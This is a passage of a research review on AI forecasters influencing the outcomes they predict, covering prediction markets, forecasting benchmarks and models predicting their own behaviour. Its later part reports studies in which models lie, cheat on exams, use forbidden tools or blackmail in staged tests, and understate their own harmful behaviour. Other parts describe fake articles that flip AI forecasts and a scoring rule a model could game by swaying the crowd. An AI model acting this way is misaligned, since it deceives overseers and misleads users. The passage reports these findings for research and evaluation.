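The same effect on individuals can produce no feedback or very strong feedback. The last row is unrealistic because no forecast reaches everyone on one side and no one on the other, but even the middle row assumes that real voters behave like players in a game.

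Other researchers doubt that forecasts affect turnout. One researcher quoted in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, had studied the question for three and a half years and found no effect on voting intentions. The researcher added that people badly misjudge a race only when the margin is large, and that only a huge bias could change the winner of such a race.

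The argument about margins is strong. The result on voting intentions is weaker evidence, because people can say they will vote and then not do it. About 93% of the people in Westwood and colleagues' survey said they would vote, whichever forecast they saw. The game is limited in a different way, because it leaves out habit, civic duty and everything else on the ballot. Field experiments avoid both problems, but their results are mixed. Telling people by telephone that a race was close raised turnout among those who answered, but sending the same message by postcard had no detectable effect. For most voters, seeing a probability on a website is probably more like getting the postcard than the phone call.

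### Market odds as public forecasts

Prediction markets are a useful comparison for AI forecasters because they also publish probabilities, which many people see. *Will Prediction Markets Affect Democracy?* (Yoon, 2026) lists deals that Kalshi has made with CNN, CNBC and Fox, and that its rival Polymarket has made with Dow Jones. *New Study Finds Prediction Markets Are Influencing Voters* (Lee, 2026) reports on a survey in which market odds shifted voters' views of which candidates were electable. That is an effect on beliefs, and people may still vote for a candidate they expect to lose.

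In *Price as Focal Point*, Nechepurenko (2026) argues that donors, party officials and journalists respond to market odds much more than voters do. After Joe Biden's debate with Donald Trump in June 2024, Polymarket's odds that Biden would withdraw rose from about 19% to about 50% by the following day. A donor who saw that number might have stopped giving, which would have weakened Biden further. But the donor had probably watched the debate too, and might have stopped because of it. Nobody knows what donors would have done without the market, and Nechepurenko calls the size of the effect an open question.

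Nechepurenko expects a price to have more influence when it lasts, when traders broadly agree, and when no rival poll or market contradicts it. The debate raised the price of a Trump victory by 11 points, but only 2 of those points remained four hours later. The July attempt to assassinate Trump also raised it by 11 points, and that rise lasted. The debate scores about 0.15 on Nechepurenko's credibility index, and the assassination attempt about 0.68. These scores predict influence rather than measure it, and they rely on an assumption about how concentrated the traders were.

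More accurate forecasters also aren't necessarily more influential. Nechepurenko cites a comparison of markets in the 2024 election cycle in which Polymarket, the most visible, was right 67% of the time, while the much smaller PredictIt was right 93% of the time. An AI forecaster that matches superforecasters may therefore have almost no influence, while a less accurate one whose forecasts appear on television may have a lot.

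The evidence is stronger in finance, where the people who read a probability often help determine the outcome. Semafor's *Kalshi banks on its predictions' accuracy* reports that hedge funds rely heavily on interest-rate probabilities when trading. In April 2024, after a report of higher-than-expected inflation, the market-implied chance of a US interest-rate cut in June fell from about 50% to 19.4% in a day. Nechepurenko points out that traders and firms used the new figure to reprice their risks. The central bank made its decision separately, so a forecast of bond prices may influence its own outcome much more than a forecast of the rate does.

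### When people think an AI has predicted them

An AI forecaster may influence people who never see its forecast. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards*, tested this with a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Box A always held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only Box B. The researchers told them that an AI had already predicted their choice, and that Box B held $3 only if the AI had predicted they would take Box B alone. Participants didn't know the prediction, and their choice could no longer change what was in Box B, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more.

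In the first study, 41% of participants gave up the certain dollar when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26% when they thought a random wheel had filled the box. In a larger second study, 42 to 45% gave it up in the AI case and 15% in the random case. Across both studies, the AI description multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70).

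Naito and Shirado conclude that over 40% of participants treated the AI as an authority on their own behaviour. That probably overstates the AI's influence, since many people also took only Box B when a random process had filled it. The AI description changed the choices of roughly 15 to 30% of participants. Predictions by human experts also had this effect. In a third study, which used everyday scenarios such as a job interview, participants gave up the sure benefit in 27% of choices when an AI made the prediction, 37% when a human expert did, and 11% when nobody did.

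No AI made predictions in these experiments, so they show how people behave when they believe in a forecaster. In the response function, that belief changes a and not b, because participants reacted without seeing a probability. An experiment that varied only the announced probability would not measure this effect.

A fourth study repeated the game for five rounds and told participants the prediction after each round. For half of them, the supposed AI always predicted that they would take both boxes. Its apparent accuracy rose from 48.5% to 69.3%, so an observer who saw only the scores would have thought the AI was learning. Participants had good reason to start taking both boxes, because Box B was empty every time.

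### Whether AI models pull human forecasters

If AI forecasts influence anyone, forecasters who use AI for research are likely to be among the first. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked for this influence on Metaculus. Spiro gave 568 settled yes-or-no questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and calculated each model's error as its forecast minus the result. The correlation between errors averaged 0.77 across pairs of models. It was 0.78 after Spiro removed the 27% of questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

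Spiro concludes that the three models act almost as a single forecaster. The correlation between their errors is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because every model's error on a question depends on the same outcome. If half of all questions resolve Yes, and two forecasters each toss their own coin to choose between 20% and 80%, their forecasts are independent but their errors have a correlation of 0.74. All three models also overestimated the chance of Yes, by 7 to 14 points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

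To test for influence, Spiro used 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. For each question, Spiro took the last community forecast before November 2022 and the first one after 1 February 2023. The community's forecasts had moved towards the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20 (p = 0.007). But news moves everyone towards the truth, so people and models can converge without influencing each other. Spiro separated the two explanations with a regression:

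change in community forecast = β₀ + β₁ × (result − old forecast) + β₂ × (models' forecast − old forecast).

The coefficient β₁ measures the community forecast's movement towards the truth, and β₂ measures any extra movement towards the models' forecasts. Spiro estimated β₂ at 0.023, so if the models were 10 points above the old community forecast, the community moved an extra 0.23 points towards them. The estimate was not statistically significant (p = 0.36, 95% confidence interval −0.027 to 0.073).

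This null result is weak evidence. If the true pull were 0.023, the study would have had only about a 23% chance of detecting it. Spiro suggests that 500 questions would be enough for a proper test, but the reported standard error implies that it would need about 1,300. The timing is a bigger problem, because the second forecast came only about two months after ChatGPT's launch, when few forecasters can have relied on it, and the models that Spiro tested did not exist yet. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, with a Brier score of 0.084 against 0.161 for the best one, so they had little reason to defer to them. That has changed now that the best AI systems match professionals. Even a clear result would have shown only an effect on other forecasters, not whether events changed too.

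Spiro also compared the models' biases on different subjects with those of the Metaculus community. Across five subjects, the correlation between the two was 0.87 before ChatGPT's release and −0.28 afterwards. Five subjects are too few to tell whether the drop was real, but the earlier similarity suggests that the models learned human biases from their training text. If so, a later finding that people and models make the same mistakes would not show that the models influenced the people.

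Shared mistakes would make any influence larger. Suppose ten AI forecasters have equal shares of the public's attention, and each is typically off by 10 points. If their mistakes are independent, some are too high and others too low, and the average forecast is typically off by 3.2 points. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.77, the average is typically off by 8.9 points, and the public reacts almost as if everyone had consulted the same system.

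Testing one system at a time can also understate the influence that several systems have together. If each of the ten systems has a feedback strength of 0.03, an experiment that changes one system's forecast will find 0.03, and that system's operator may reasonably ignore it. But if a new base model moves all ten forecasts together, their combined feedback strength is 0.30. All ten forecasts would then be wrong, even though each system's own influence is small.

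### Trading on forecasts

Operators can affect market prices without publishing anything. FutureSearch's *From Forecasts to a Portfolio* describes a simple rule for Kalshi: buy Yes when the forecast is above the market price, and buy No when it is below. Each purchase pushes the price towards the forecast. An operator with enough money who keeps buying until no profit is left will move the price to the forecast, and anyone can then read the private forecast from the market.

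Preseen, whose founder reported the $2 million gain on Kalshi, has probably moved many prices in this way. Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that a skilled bettor can put only a few thousand dollars into a typical mispriced market before the price corrects. AI systems get round this limit by betting on hundreds of markets a week. If Preseen made, say, $300 per bet, its $2 million would have taken about 6,700 bets, or 220 a week for seven months. Rival bots had begun to compete for the same bets, so Preseen did not cause all of the correction.

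Small bets can move many political markets. Yoon cites research finding that a $3,500 bet could move prices in 97% of markets on the 2026 midterms by at least 5 cents, which is 5 percentage points because a winning contract pays $1. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) examined 7,466 markets on that year's congressional races and found that 87% held less than $10,000. Most of the money was in four races. So the prices that are easiest to move are mostly in markets that few people watch.

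A trade can also move a price much more than it moves the probability of the event. If a trade raises a candidate's price by 5 points, and each point raises the candidate's real chance of winning by 0.02 percentage points, the trade adds 0.1 percentage points to that chance. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* reports a similar view from Hall, a researcher who reviewed past attempts to manipulate markets. Hall found that markets are not easy to manipulate, except where little money is at stake, and that it is unclear whether manipulation would sway enough voters to decide an election.

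To protect its money from other people's influence, FutureSearch screens out Kalshi questions that involve insider information or moral hazard, where someone with a bet on an event might also be able to bring it about. As a result, its system's trading record comes mostly from questions on which the system's own influence is likely to be small.

### Forecasts that come back as evidence

AI forecasters read the web, where they can find pages and prices that earlier forecasts have influenced. Suppose a system's forecast is 10 points too high, and its operator's trades raise the market price by 5 points. If the system gives that price half the weight in its next forecast, the original mistake adds 2.5 points to the new forecast and looks like support from the market, even though nothing about the event has changed.

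In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) found that a single fake news article reversed 74 to 82% of the AI forecasts that had originally disagreed with it, depending on the model. A genuine article in the same position changed forecasts about a third as often. Zhang and Stadie also rebuilt two leading forecasting systems from published descriptions, and the systems' own searches returned the fake article in about 90% of runs.

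These were invented news reports, and a page that only repeats someone's probability should have less effect. But the models tend to copy market forecasts, which suggests that such a page would still have some effect. A rival that reads the AI systems' reasoning on Bright Line Watch could also adopt the arguments without noticing that another forecaster made them.

Average accuracy doesn't reliably reveal this problem. It barely changed in Zhang and Stadie's experiments because the fake articles made some forecasts better and others worse. To find out whether a system is influenced by pages that its own earlier forecasts affected, a tester has to compare its forecasts with and without those pages. The tester should also save a copy of the evidence before publishing anything. Otherwise, the forecasts meant to show what would have happened without publication may already be influenced by what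 was published.

### The case that forecasts change little

Many people who follow forecasting closely doubt that it affects decisions much. Alexander points out that governments keep policies that no honest expert supports, and sees no obvious reason why adding an AI expert would change that. He also notes that clever people with access to an AI still post claims that it could quickly refute. More hopefully, he suggests that a long run of good forecasts might gradually teach people to trust them. Nechepurenko takes the influence of markets seriously, but cites earlier research which found that public forecasts have mixed and often overstated effects on behaviour.

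The sceptics are probably right, for now, about public forecasts of national elections or treaties. Most of the people who could affect the outcome never see the forecast, those who do have other sources, and few of them change what they do. A feedback strength near zero is a reasonable starting assumption, although it could quickly become wrong if one system gained the authority that Alexander imagines.

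The argument is much weaker when the reader controls the outcome, as a company does with its own products. Alexander expects businesses to ask AI forecasters how much money a new product will make before starting work on it. The influence is also easier to measure here, because an operator with many business clients could randomly show or withhold its forecasts before the clients decide whether to go ahead. If seeing a forecast changed the share of projects approved by 10 percentage points, about 390 decisions in each group would usually be enough to detect the change.

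## What existing forecasting benchmarks can and cannot show

An experiment like that needs willing clients and a lot of decisions. Benchmarks already hold many thousands of AI forecasts with known results, but most of them can't show whether forecasters leave out their own influence. Their designers wanted to measure accuracy, and mostly hid the forecasts from anyone who might act on them or asked about events that readers can't change.

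### How the main benchmarks work

ForecastBench releases 500 questions every two weeks. Half are what Bastani and colleagues call dataset questions, which a program writes from templates and public data. One was whether the Philippines would have more riots than usual. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and one of these was whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. Under the original rules, described in *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), teams receive the questions 24 hours before their forecasts are due, and forecasts on the dataset questions cover periods from a week to ten years.

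Karger and colleagues also publish datasets of the models' forecasts and reasons, so some long-range forecasts could be public years before the result. But each forecast would be one row among many thousands, and people who could affect the outcome, such as potential rioters in the Philippines, are unlikely to see it. The feedback strength is probably close to zero for nearly all of these questions, apart from a few about share prices.

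A model can also improve its ForecastBench score by influencing the crowd. A market question can take years to settle, and until then Karger and colleagues score each forecast by its squared distance from the previous day's crowd forecast. Suppose a model's forecast is 60% when the crowd's is 40%. If the crowd reads the model's forecast and moves to 50%, the model's penalty falls from 0.04 to 0.01, even though the outcome is still unknown. The scoring also penalizes a model that correctly accounts for how readers' reactions to its forecast will affect the outcome, until the crowd accounts for them too.

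Metaculus is stricter about secrecy. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, its spring 2026 bot tournament opened a new question every two hours and closed it after 90 minutes. Metaculus hid both the bots' and the professionals' forecasts, and scored those that stood when each question closed. These rules prevent copying, but they don't guarantee that a forecast stays secret until the event. The tournament ended on 15 April, but one question asked whether Anthropic would be on the US government's list of supply chain risks on 1 May. People could have read a forecast released between those dates, though a bot contest probably doesn't have many readers.

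Bots also forecast in more public places. Metaculus runs its own bots on most of the open questions on its main site, and outside bots compete in the Metaculus Cup. The main site shows participants the community's combined forecast while questions are still open. People who work on a subject may well read that forecast, but any one bot has little effect on it.

Prophet Arena's public website shows each model's probability and reasons before the event, according to the University of Chicago's *Breaking New Ground in Machine Learning and AI*. Its questions have covered petrol prices, recessions, vaccine recommendations and whether AI regulation would become US federal law before 2026. The models' answers to the regulation question ranged from 35% to 75%. Haifeng Xu, who leads the project, hopes people will use such forecasts to plan ahead, which is how a forecast can affect events.

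Most of Prophet Arena's questions leave little room for a forecast to influence the outcome, because they are about sport, and a forecast on a research website won't change the result of a game. The benchmark takes 20 new events a day from Kalshi, gives every model the same news and market prices, and asks for forecasts at several points before the result (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025, *LLM-as-a-Prophet*). It then scores the models on accuracy, calibration and the return they would have made by betting. Of the 1,367 events in the paper, 76% were about sport and 7% about politics.

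If traders have already allowed for how people will react to published forecasts, a model can include that allowance in its forecast just by copying the market price. A good score on a question that readers can affect therefore wouldn't show that the model had reasoned about how readers would react.

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) is one of two benchmarks from 2026 that use prediction markets more directly. Each system submits a coded fingerprint of its forecasts before a deadline and reveals the forecasts afterwards. This prevents systems from changing their forecasts after the deadline or copying one another's before it, but the forecasts can become public while the events are still undecided.

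*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, and later had them trade on Polymarket too. Zhang and colleagues state that the models' positions are too small to move prices materially. That is plausible for busy markets, but the rules let each model put 15% of its account into one market, so six models that agreed could have put in about $9,000 together. The research that Yoon cites found that $3,500 was enough to move most markets on the 2026 midterms. The Kalshi questions also include an AI category with markets on model rankings, where a model may be betting on what its own developer does next.

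### Why a backtest cannot reveal the omission

In a backtest, the outcome is settled before the model makes its forecast, so the forecast can't affect it. The feedback strength is therefore zero on every question, and a forecaster makes no mistake by ignoring its own influence.

Suppose a developer tests models on 1,000 old bills like the one with the response function f(p) = 0.20 + 0.50p. Nobody published forecasts for these bills, and about 200 passed. A model that always predicts 20% has an average Brier score of 0.16, while one that always predicts 40%, the correct public forecast for a new bill, scores 0.20. The test correctly favours the first model for the old bills, but if the operator publishes that model's 20% forecast for a new bill, the bill's chance of passing rises to 30%.

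Training on past questions also never corrects a model for ignoring how readers might respond to its forecasts, and it would teach a model that allows for their response to stop doing so. Operators are beginning to train their own forecasting models. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that one such operator, Torchcast, had the top three entries on ForecastBench's preliminary ranking in July 2026. If such training uses past events, putting the questions in date order won't solve the problem, because every outcome still comes before the model's forecast.

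A model could learn something about how forecasts influence outcomes from past events, such as voters' reactions to a famous poll. Those examples involve other people's forecasts, so the model would still have to work out that its own can have the same effect. Backtests can also catch a model that underestimates AI progress in general, since past outcomes reflect whatever AI had changed by then.

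Live tests with sealed forecasts also rule out influence through readers, because a forecast that nobody sees can't change anyone's behaviour. But the outcome can still be influenced in other ways before the question resolves. The operator can trade, the developer can release a product, and AI can speed up the work being forecast.

### Faults that look like self-influence

Backtests are popular because waiting for results takes months. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes several ways that answers leak into backtests, and some of these leaks could easily be mistaken for evidence about self-influence.

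A benchmark's choice of questions can leak the answers. If someone in 2024 tests a model on whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036, the answer must be Yes, because a No could not be known until 2036. Paleka and colleagues found that answers could be deduced this way for at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and at least 10% in another.

The same selection can make an unbiased forecaster look as if it underestimates AI progress. Suppose 100 questions ask whether AI will reach various milestones by the end of 2030, and a forecaster correctly gives each a 30% chance. By the end of 2026, ten of the milestones have been reached and the other ninety questions are still open. A researcher who collects only the settled questions finds that all ten resolved Yes, although the forecaster gave each a 30% chance. Questions written afterwards from news stories have a similar bias, because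 journalists report product launches more often than they report that nothing was launched. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be checked by the time of the test, which for milestones means waiting until the deadline.

Search tools can leak answers too. Paleka and colleagues searched for the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, restricted to pages from before the announcement, and got a page dated January 2024 that mentioned the prize. Even correctly dated pages can give hints, because the search engine may rank them using information from after the cutoff. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only during the pandemic.

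This sort of leak can make a model seem to predict how readers will react to a forecast. Suppose parents reacted to a public forecast of measles and prevented the outbreak. In a backtest, a model that has picked up a hint of the result will give the outbreak a low probability. A tester might then wrongly credit the model with anticipating the parents' reaction.

Leaks don't always affect scores much. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) gave models date-filtered news summaries for 334 questions. For another 130, the summaries used only news collected on the day each question opened. The models did about equally well on both sets. But testers usually can't know in advance which questions have leaked, and a handful of leaked questions could produce a small difference between two groups.

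Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not reliably stop it from using that knowledge. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) asked three open-weight models to forecast US interest rates, inflation and growth a year ahead. One prompt gave the date as May 2005, listed the latest economic figures and told the model to use no other knowledge from after May 2002. A second prompt changed only the dates of the forecast and the figures, moving them to around 2030. A model that obeyed the instruction should give the same range of forecasts for both prompts, since 2005 and 2030 are both well after the May 2002 cutoff.

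Eliseev and Seleznev repeated this for 80 quarterly dates, with 100 forecasts for each version. All three models failed on all three economic measures. A model could also fail because it reacts to the date itself, without using knowledge of later events. Eliseev and Seleznev checked for this by varying the future date and mostly found smaller differences, so knowledge of what really happened is the more likely explanation.

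A tester cannot reliably get a forecast that assumes no influence by telling a model that it is 2019 and that nobody uses AI forecasters yet. The model might still draw on what it knows about later years, or react to the date, and the tester could mistake either for a response to the lack of users.

### Auditing the records for influence

Benchmark records can show whether AI forecasters misjudge events that they, their makers or AI in general can affect. A tester would label each question by which of these three, if any, could affect its result, without looking at the forecasts or the outcome. The tester would then compare the forecasters' average error on each group with their average error on questions that none of the three could affect.

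| Question | What could affect the result | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Will OpenAI file to go public by 15 March 2026? | OpenAI decides | Developer |
| Will a given share price rise this month? | The operator may trade on its forecast | Operator |
| Will AI regulation become US federal law before 2026? | Campaigners may read forecasts, and developers lobby | Readers and developer |
| Will an AI system score above 50% on a hard mathematics test? | Better models | AI progress |
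| Will March 2026 be the warmest March on record? | Nothing that a forecaster does in time | None |

Some labels depend on which model the forecaster is built on. Whether OpenAI goes public is a question about the developer for a bot built on GPT, but about a rival for a bot built on Claude. The tester also has to record the direction of the influence. If AI progress makes Yes more likely on one question and No more likely on another, the errors will cancel out unless the tester reverses the sign of one.

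Averaging the signed error, which is the forecast minus the result, measures a forecaster's bias. A 30% forecast has a signed error of −0.70 if the event happens and +0.30 if it doesn't. Over many questions, an unbiased forecaster's signed errors average about zero. Brier scores are much less suitable for measuring bias, because a constant bias of 5 percentage points adds only 0.0025 to the average score, and the score doesn't show the bias's direction.

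To have an 80% chance of detecting a bias of size d at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s²/d²

questions, where s is the standard deviation of the errors. For a bias of 5 points and a standard deviation of 0.4, n = 7.84 × 0.16/0.0025, or about 500. The 0.4 is realistic, since a well-calibrated forecaster with a Brier score of 0.16 has errors that vary by this much. With a Brier score of 0.10, about 310 questions would be enough.

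These 500 questions are enough only to test whether the average error in one group differs from zero. The audit compares two groups, and because both averages are uncertain, it needs about 1,000 questions in each. Unaffected questions are easy to find, and with nine of them for every affected one, the audit needs only about 560 affected questions.

Even 560 questions would take a long time to collect. Only about 166 of the 297 questions in the Metaculus spring tournament were yes-or-no. If AI or its developers could affect the outcomes of one in ten of those, each tournament would supply about 17 usable questions, and three tournaments a year would take about eleven years to reach 560. Adding more bots barely helps, because 173 bots answering the same 17 questions are still tested on only 17 outcomes. ForecastBench has more questions, but in the version that Paleka and colleagues tabulated,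 only 259 of 6,402 were about science and technology, while 3,353 were about security and defence. A tester would probably have to combine several benchmarks and write extra questions.

Questions about AI also tend to resolve the same way, since one unexpectedly good model can settle ten of them at once. If the errors within each such group of ten have a correlation of 0.1, the number of affected questions needed almost doubles. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster can top a ranking by betting everything on one assumption that many questions share, such as who will win an election. Similarly, a system that always assumed very fast AI progress would seem to account well for AI's influence in a year when progress was fast, but would forecast badly in a slow year. The audit should therefore cover several years.

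A tester can use fewer questions by comparing each forecast with the market price for the same event. Both are scored against the same outcome, so much of the luck cancels out. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that about 350 forecasts are enough to detect an advantage of 0.02 in Brier score over the market. But traders may share the forecaster's blind spot, and then the comparison would not reveal it.

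If the audit did find a gap, it might have a cause other than forecasters ignoring their own influence. The reminder in the Metaculus prompt that the world mostly changes slowly could make bots underrate any rapid change, so fast-moving subjects unrelated to AI would be a better comparison than global temperatures. Mistakes in recording results could also create a gap. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1 to 5% for outcomes determined with an AI search tool. If 3% of results are wrong, events with a true chance of 2% will appear to happen almost 5% of the time.

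Sealed tournaments provide a check on the audit. Nobody outside can see the forecasts, so there should be no gap on questions where a forecast could influence the outcome only through its readers. A gap would mean something is wrong with the labels or the comparison.

### How well AI forecasters predict AI

The works above don't report a separate score for questions about AI progress on ForecastBench, the Metaculus tournament or Prophet Arena. Metaculus has an artificial intelligence category, but it compares bots with professionals only by question type, such as yes-or-no or numeric. Bastani and colleagues separate dataset questions from market questions, and Yang and colleagues don't list AI among their event categories.

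The closest substitute is Lu's breakdown of Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024. All twelve models did worse on science and technology than overall. OpenAI's o3, the best of them, had a Brier score of 0.149 on science and technology, 0.135 overall and 0.120 on politics. This is weak evidence about AI's influence because the category covers much more than AI, its questions may be harder, and the scores don't show whether the models expected too much change or too little. The models are also old now.

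The evidence about people is better. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, mostly early in their careers and many working in AI, predicted the state of the field at the end of 2025.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, where 1 is the human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
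| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The survey respondents made errors about AI in both directions. Their forecasts were close on two of the five tests, too high on one and too low on two, and they expected far more public concern than there was. Their largest error was on revenue. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI estimates that even with the correct one, the growth rates they expected would have produced at most about $19 billion. If an AI forecaster made the same errors, it would be hard to conclude that it had overlooked its own influence in particular.

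The survey also asked about OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for a higher rating in cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and 65% for models acting autonomously. All three ratings rose. If the forecasts were right and the three events were independent, the chance of all three rising was 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.65, or about 12%, so the result is only slight evidence of a bias. A fourth question, about persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category in April. OpenAI could decide the answers to these questions, or cancel them, regardless of what its models could do.

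Some people did think about what developers might do, and it made their forecasts worse. On Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, many expected companies to avoid reporting high scores for fear of unwelcome scrutiny. Epoch AI thinks this is one of the two main reasons the median forecast was 20 points too low. A forecaster can take a developer's influence into account and still misjudge it. AI forecasters could answer later editions of the survey for a direct comparison with people, but the 2025 edition had only eleven questions, far too few to detect a 5-point bias.

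## Testing what a language model knows about itself

An AI forecaster can account for its own effect on an outcome only if it can predict, at least roughly, what it will say and do. This is easy when a system publishes a single forecast, because it sets the number itself and only has to predict how readers will respond. It is harder if readers see the average of many separate runs, if the system will revise its forecast every week, or if the same base model will do some of the work the question is about. Researchers have mostly studied self-prediction of simpler behaviour, such as choosing a word or giving in to a user who disagrees.

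### Models that predict their own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked language models to predict their own behaviour. For example, a model had to say what the second letter of its answer would be if someone asked it to continue a given list of countries. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning. At first they were about as accurate as someone who always guesses the most common answer. The researchers then trained them further on 30,000 examples of the models' own behaviour, and GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of task rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

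An outsider could also learn a lot from such examples, so Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to predict a different model, Llama 70B, using as many examples as Llama had received. GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time, while Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time. Extra examples didn't close the gap. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it, so the gap wasn't only because one model was more capable. Binder and colleagues concluded that models have privileged access, meaning information about themselves that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks.

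The advantage disappeared on behaviour that is more like forecasting. Models couldn't predict the sentiment or even the length of a film review they would write any better than by guessing the most common answer. In predicting whether Llama would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?", Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. Binder and colleagues suspect that a model predicts its own behaviour by working out a short answer internally and then picking out the letter it was asked about. If so, this method won't work for a forecast that depends on reading 200 web pages.

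Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) raised a different objection in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. If a model answers questions about itself by guessing what would be sensible, its guesses will still fit its behaviour better than another model's would, because the same tendencies produce both its guesses and its behaviour. To test whether the answers reflect self-knowledge, a researcher has to compare the model with a near-copy.

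Song and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, some of which differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. They asked each model which of two sentences was better English, and compared its answers with the probabilities that it and the other models assigned to the sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched a near-copy's. This weakens the case for privileged access but doesn't refute it, because they tested only grammar and word choice and didn't train the models to predict themselves. They also accept that larger commercial models might do better.

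### Nine evaluations and a question about AI in general

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models can predict how they tend to behave, rather than their next word. They used nine evaluations, which measured:

- discrimination in decisions such as loans and parole
- giving in to users who disagree
- accuracy on exam questions
- choosing wrong exam answers that earn more points
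- using forbidden tools under pressure
- lying under pressure
- breaking an airline's booking policy
- passing airline customers to human staff
- blackmail, leaks and similar acts in staged scenarios.

The test covered twelve model entries: six small and mid-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the last three each with reasoning on and off.

Each evaluation has several conditions. In the evaluation of giving in, each condition is an exam subject, and the measured rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when a user insists on a different one. The model predicts its rate for each subject, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A model that correctly predicts it will give in more often on law than on mathematics therefore gets credit, even if both predictions are too low.

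The measured rates are uncertain. If a model gives in on 30% of law questions in the long run, a sample of 20 could easily show 20% or 40%, so even a perfect predictor would not reach a correlation of 1. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the highest correlation it could reach, which they call the noise ceiling. They left out any combination of model and evaluation with a ceiling below about 0.71.

Their most important control replaces "you" with "capable AI agents in general" in the question of how often "you" would do something, and leaves the rest of the question unchanged. If a model's answer about itself draws on self-knowledge, it should predict the model's behaviour better than its answer to the generic question does.

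| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from the same description | +0.16 |
| The model on itself, from its measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 on the model, from the same measured rates | +0.28 |
| The model on itself, from the exact test items | +0.24 |
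| The model on AI agents in general, from the exact test items | +0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, averaged, from the exact test items | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | +0.53 |

Giving models information improved their predictions, but asking them about themselves did not. When given the exact items, they predicted slightly better with the generic question than with the personal one, although the difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval for the personal question's advantage −0.10 to +0.03). Claude Sonnet 4, as an outsider, made better predictions from a model's own record than the model itself did.

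The +0.35 for other models' answers is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it looks, because averaging several predictions cancels out some of their mistakes. A fairer comparison takes one model's answers at a time. On average, a model's answers about itself correlated almost as strongly with another model's behaviour (+0.25) as with its own (+0.27).

This would mean little if all the models behaved alike, since there would be nothing specific to each model to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the model-specific share of behaviour as 1 − (r/c)², where r is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and c is the noise ceiling. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, for example, the share is 0.56. The estimated share was only about 0.04 for exam accuracy, where models find the same subjects hard, but about 0.97 for breaking airline policy. The models did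 badly on the airline evaluation too, though it had only seven conditions per model and showed them only the start of a long conversation.

The models may still have some self-knowledge. With the exact items, a model's predictions about itself added a little information beyond what the other models' behaviour showed (a partial correlation of +0.12), but careful reading of the questions could also explain this without any self-knowledge. The larger models' self-reports were not detectably better than the smaller ones', but the confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.12 to +0.17, so a real improvement is possible.

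Blandfort and Pawar wrote down 13 expected results before scoring the final data. Nine held, one held partly and three failed. One of the nine was that performance would not drop when the question no longer referred to the model itself.

### The flattering bias

Models gave more favourable answers about themselves than about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, the rates they gave for themselves were 15 percentage points lower, or 9 points lower with the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they gave themselves higher rates.

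The wording probably explains part of this. Asking a model about "you" invites a policy statement, such as "I would not", which becomes a rate of zero, while asking about AI agents in general invites an estimate of how often something happens. In a check on the six smaller models, 72% of answers about themselves were exactly zero when they had only a description of the situation, compared with 49% of answers about AI in general.

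A model's prediction about itself can be more flattering than its prediction about AI in general without being less accurate. When models had only a description of the exam with misleading points, their predictions of their own cheating were 2 points too low on average, while their predictions for AI in general were 31 points too high. Across all nine evaluations, the average size of the error was about the same, at 25 points for the personal question and 27 for the generic one. Blandfort and Pawar recommend the generic question, which makes sense for a safety audit, where understating harm is the worse mistake. The case for it is weaker for someone who only wants the most accurate rate.

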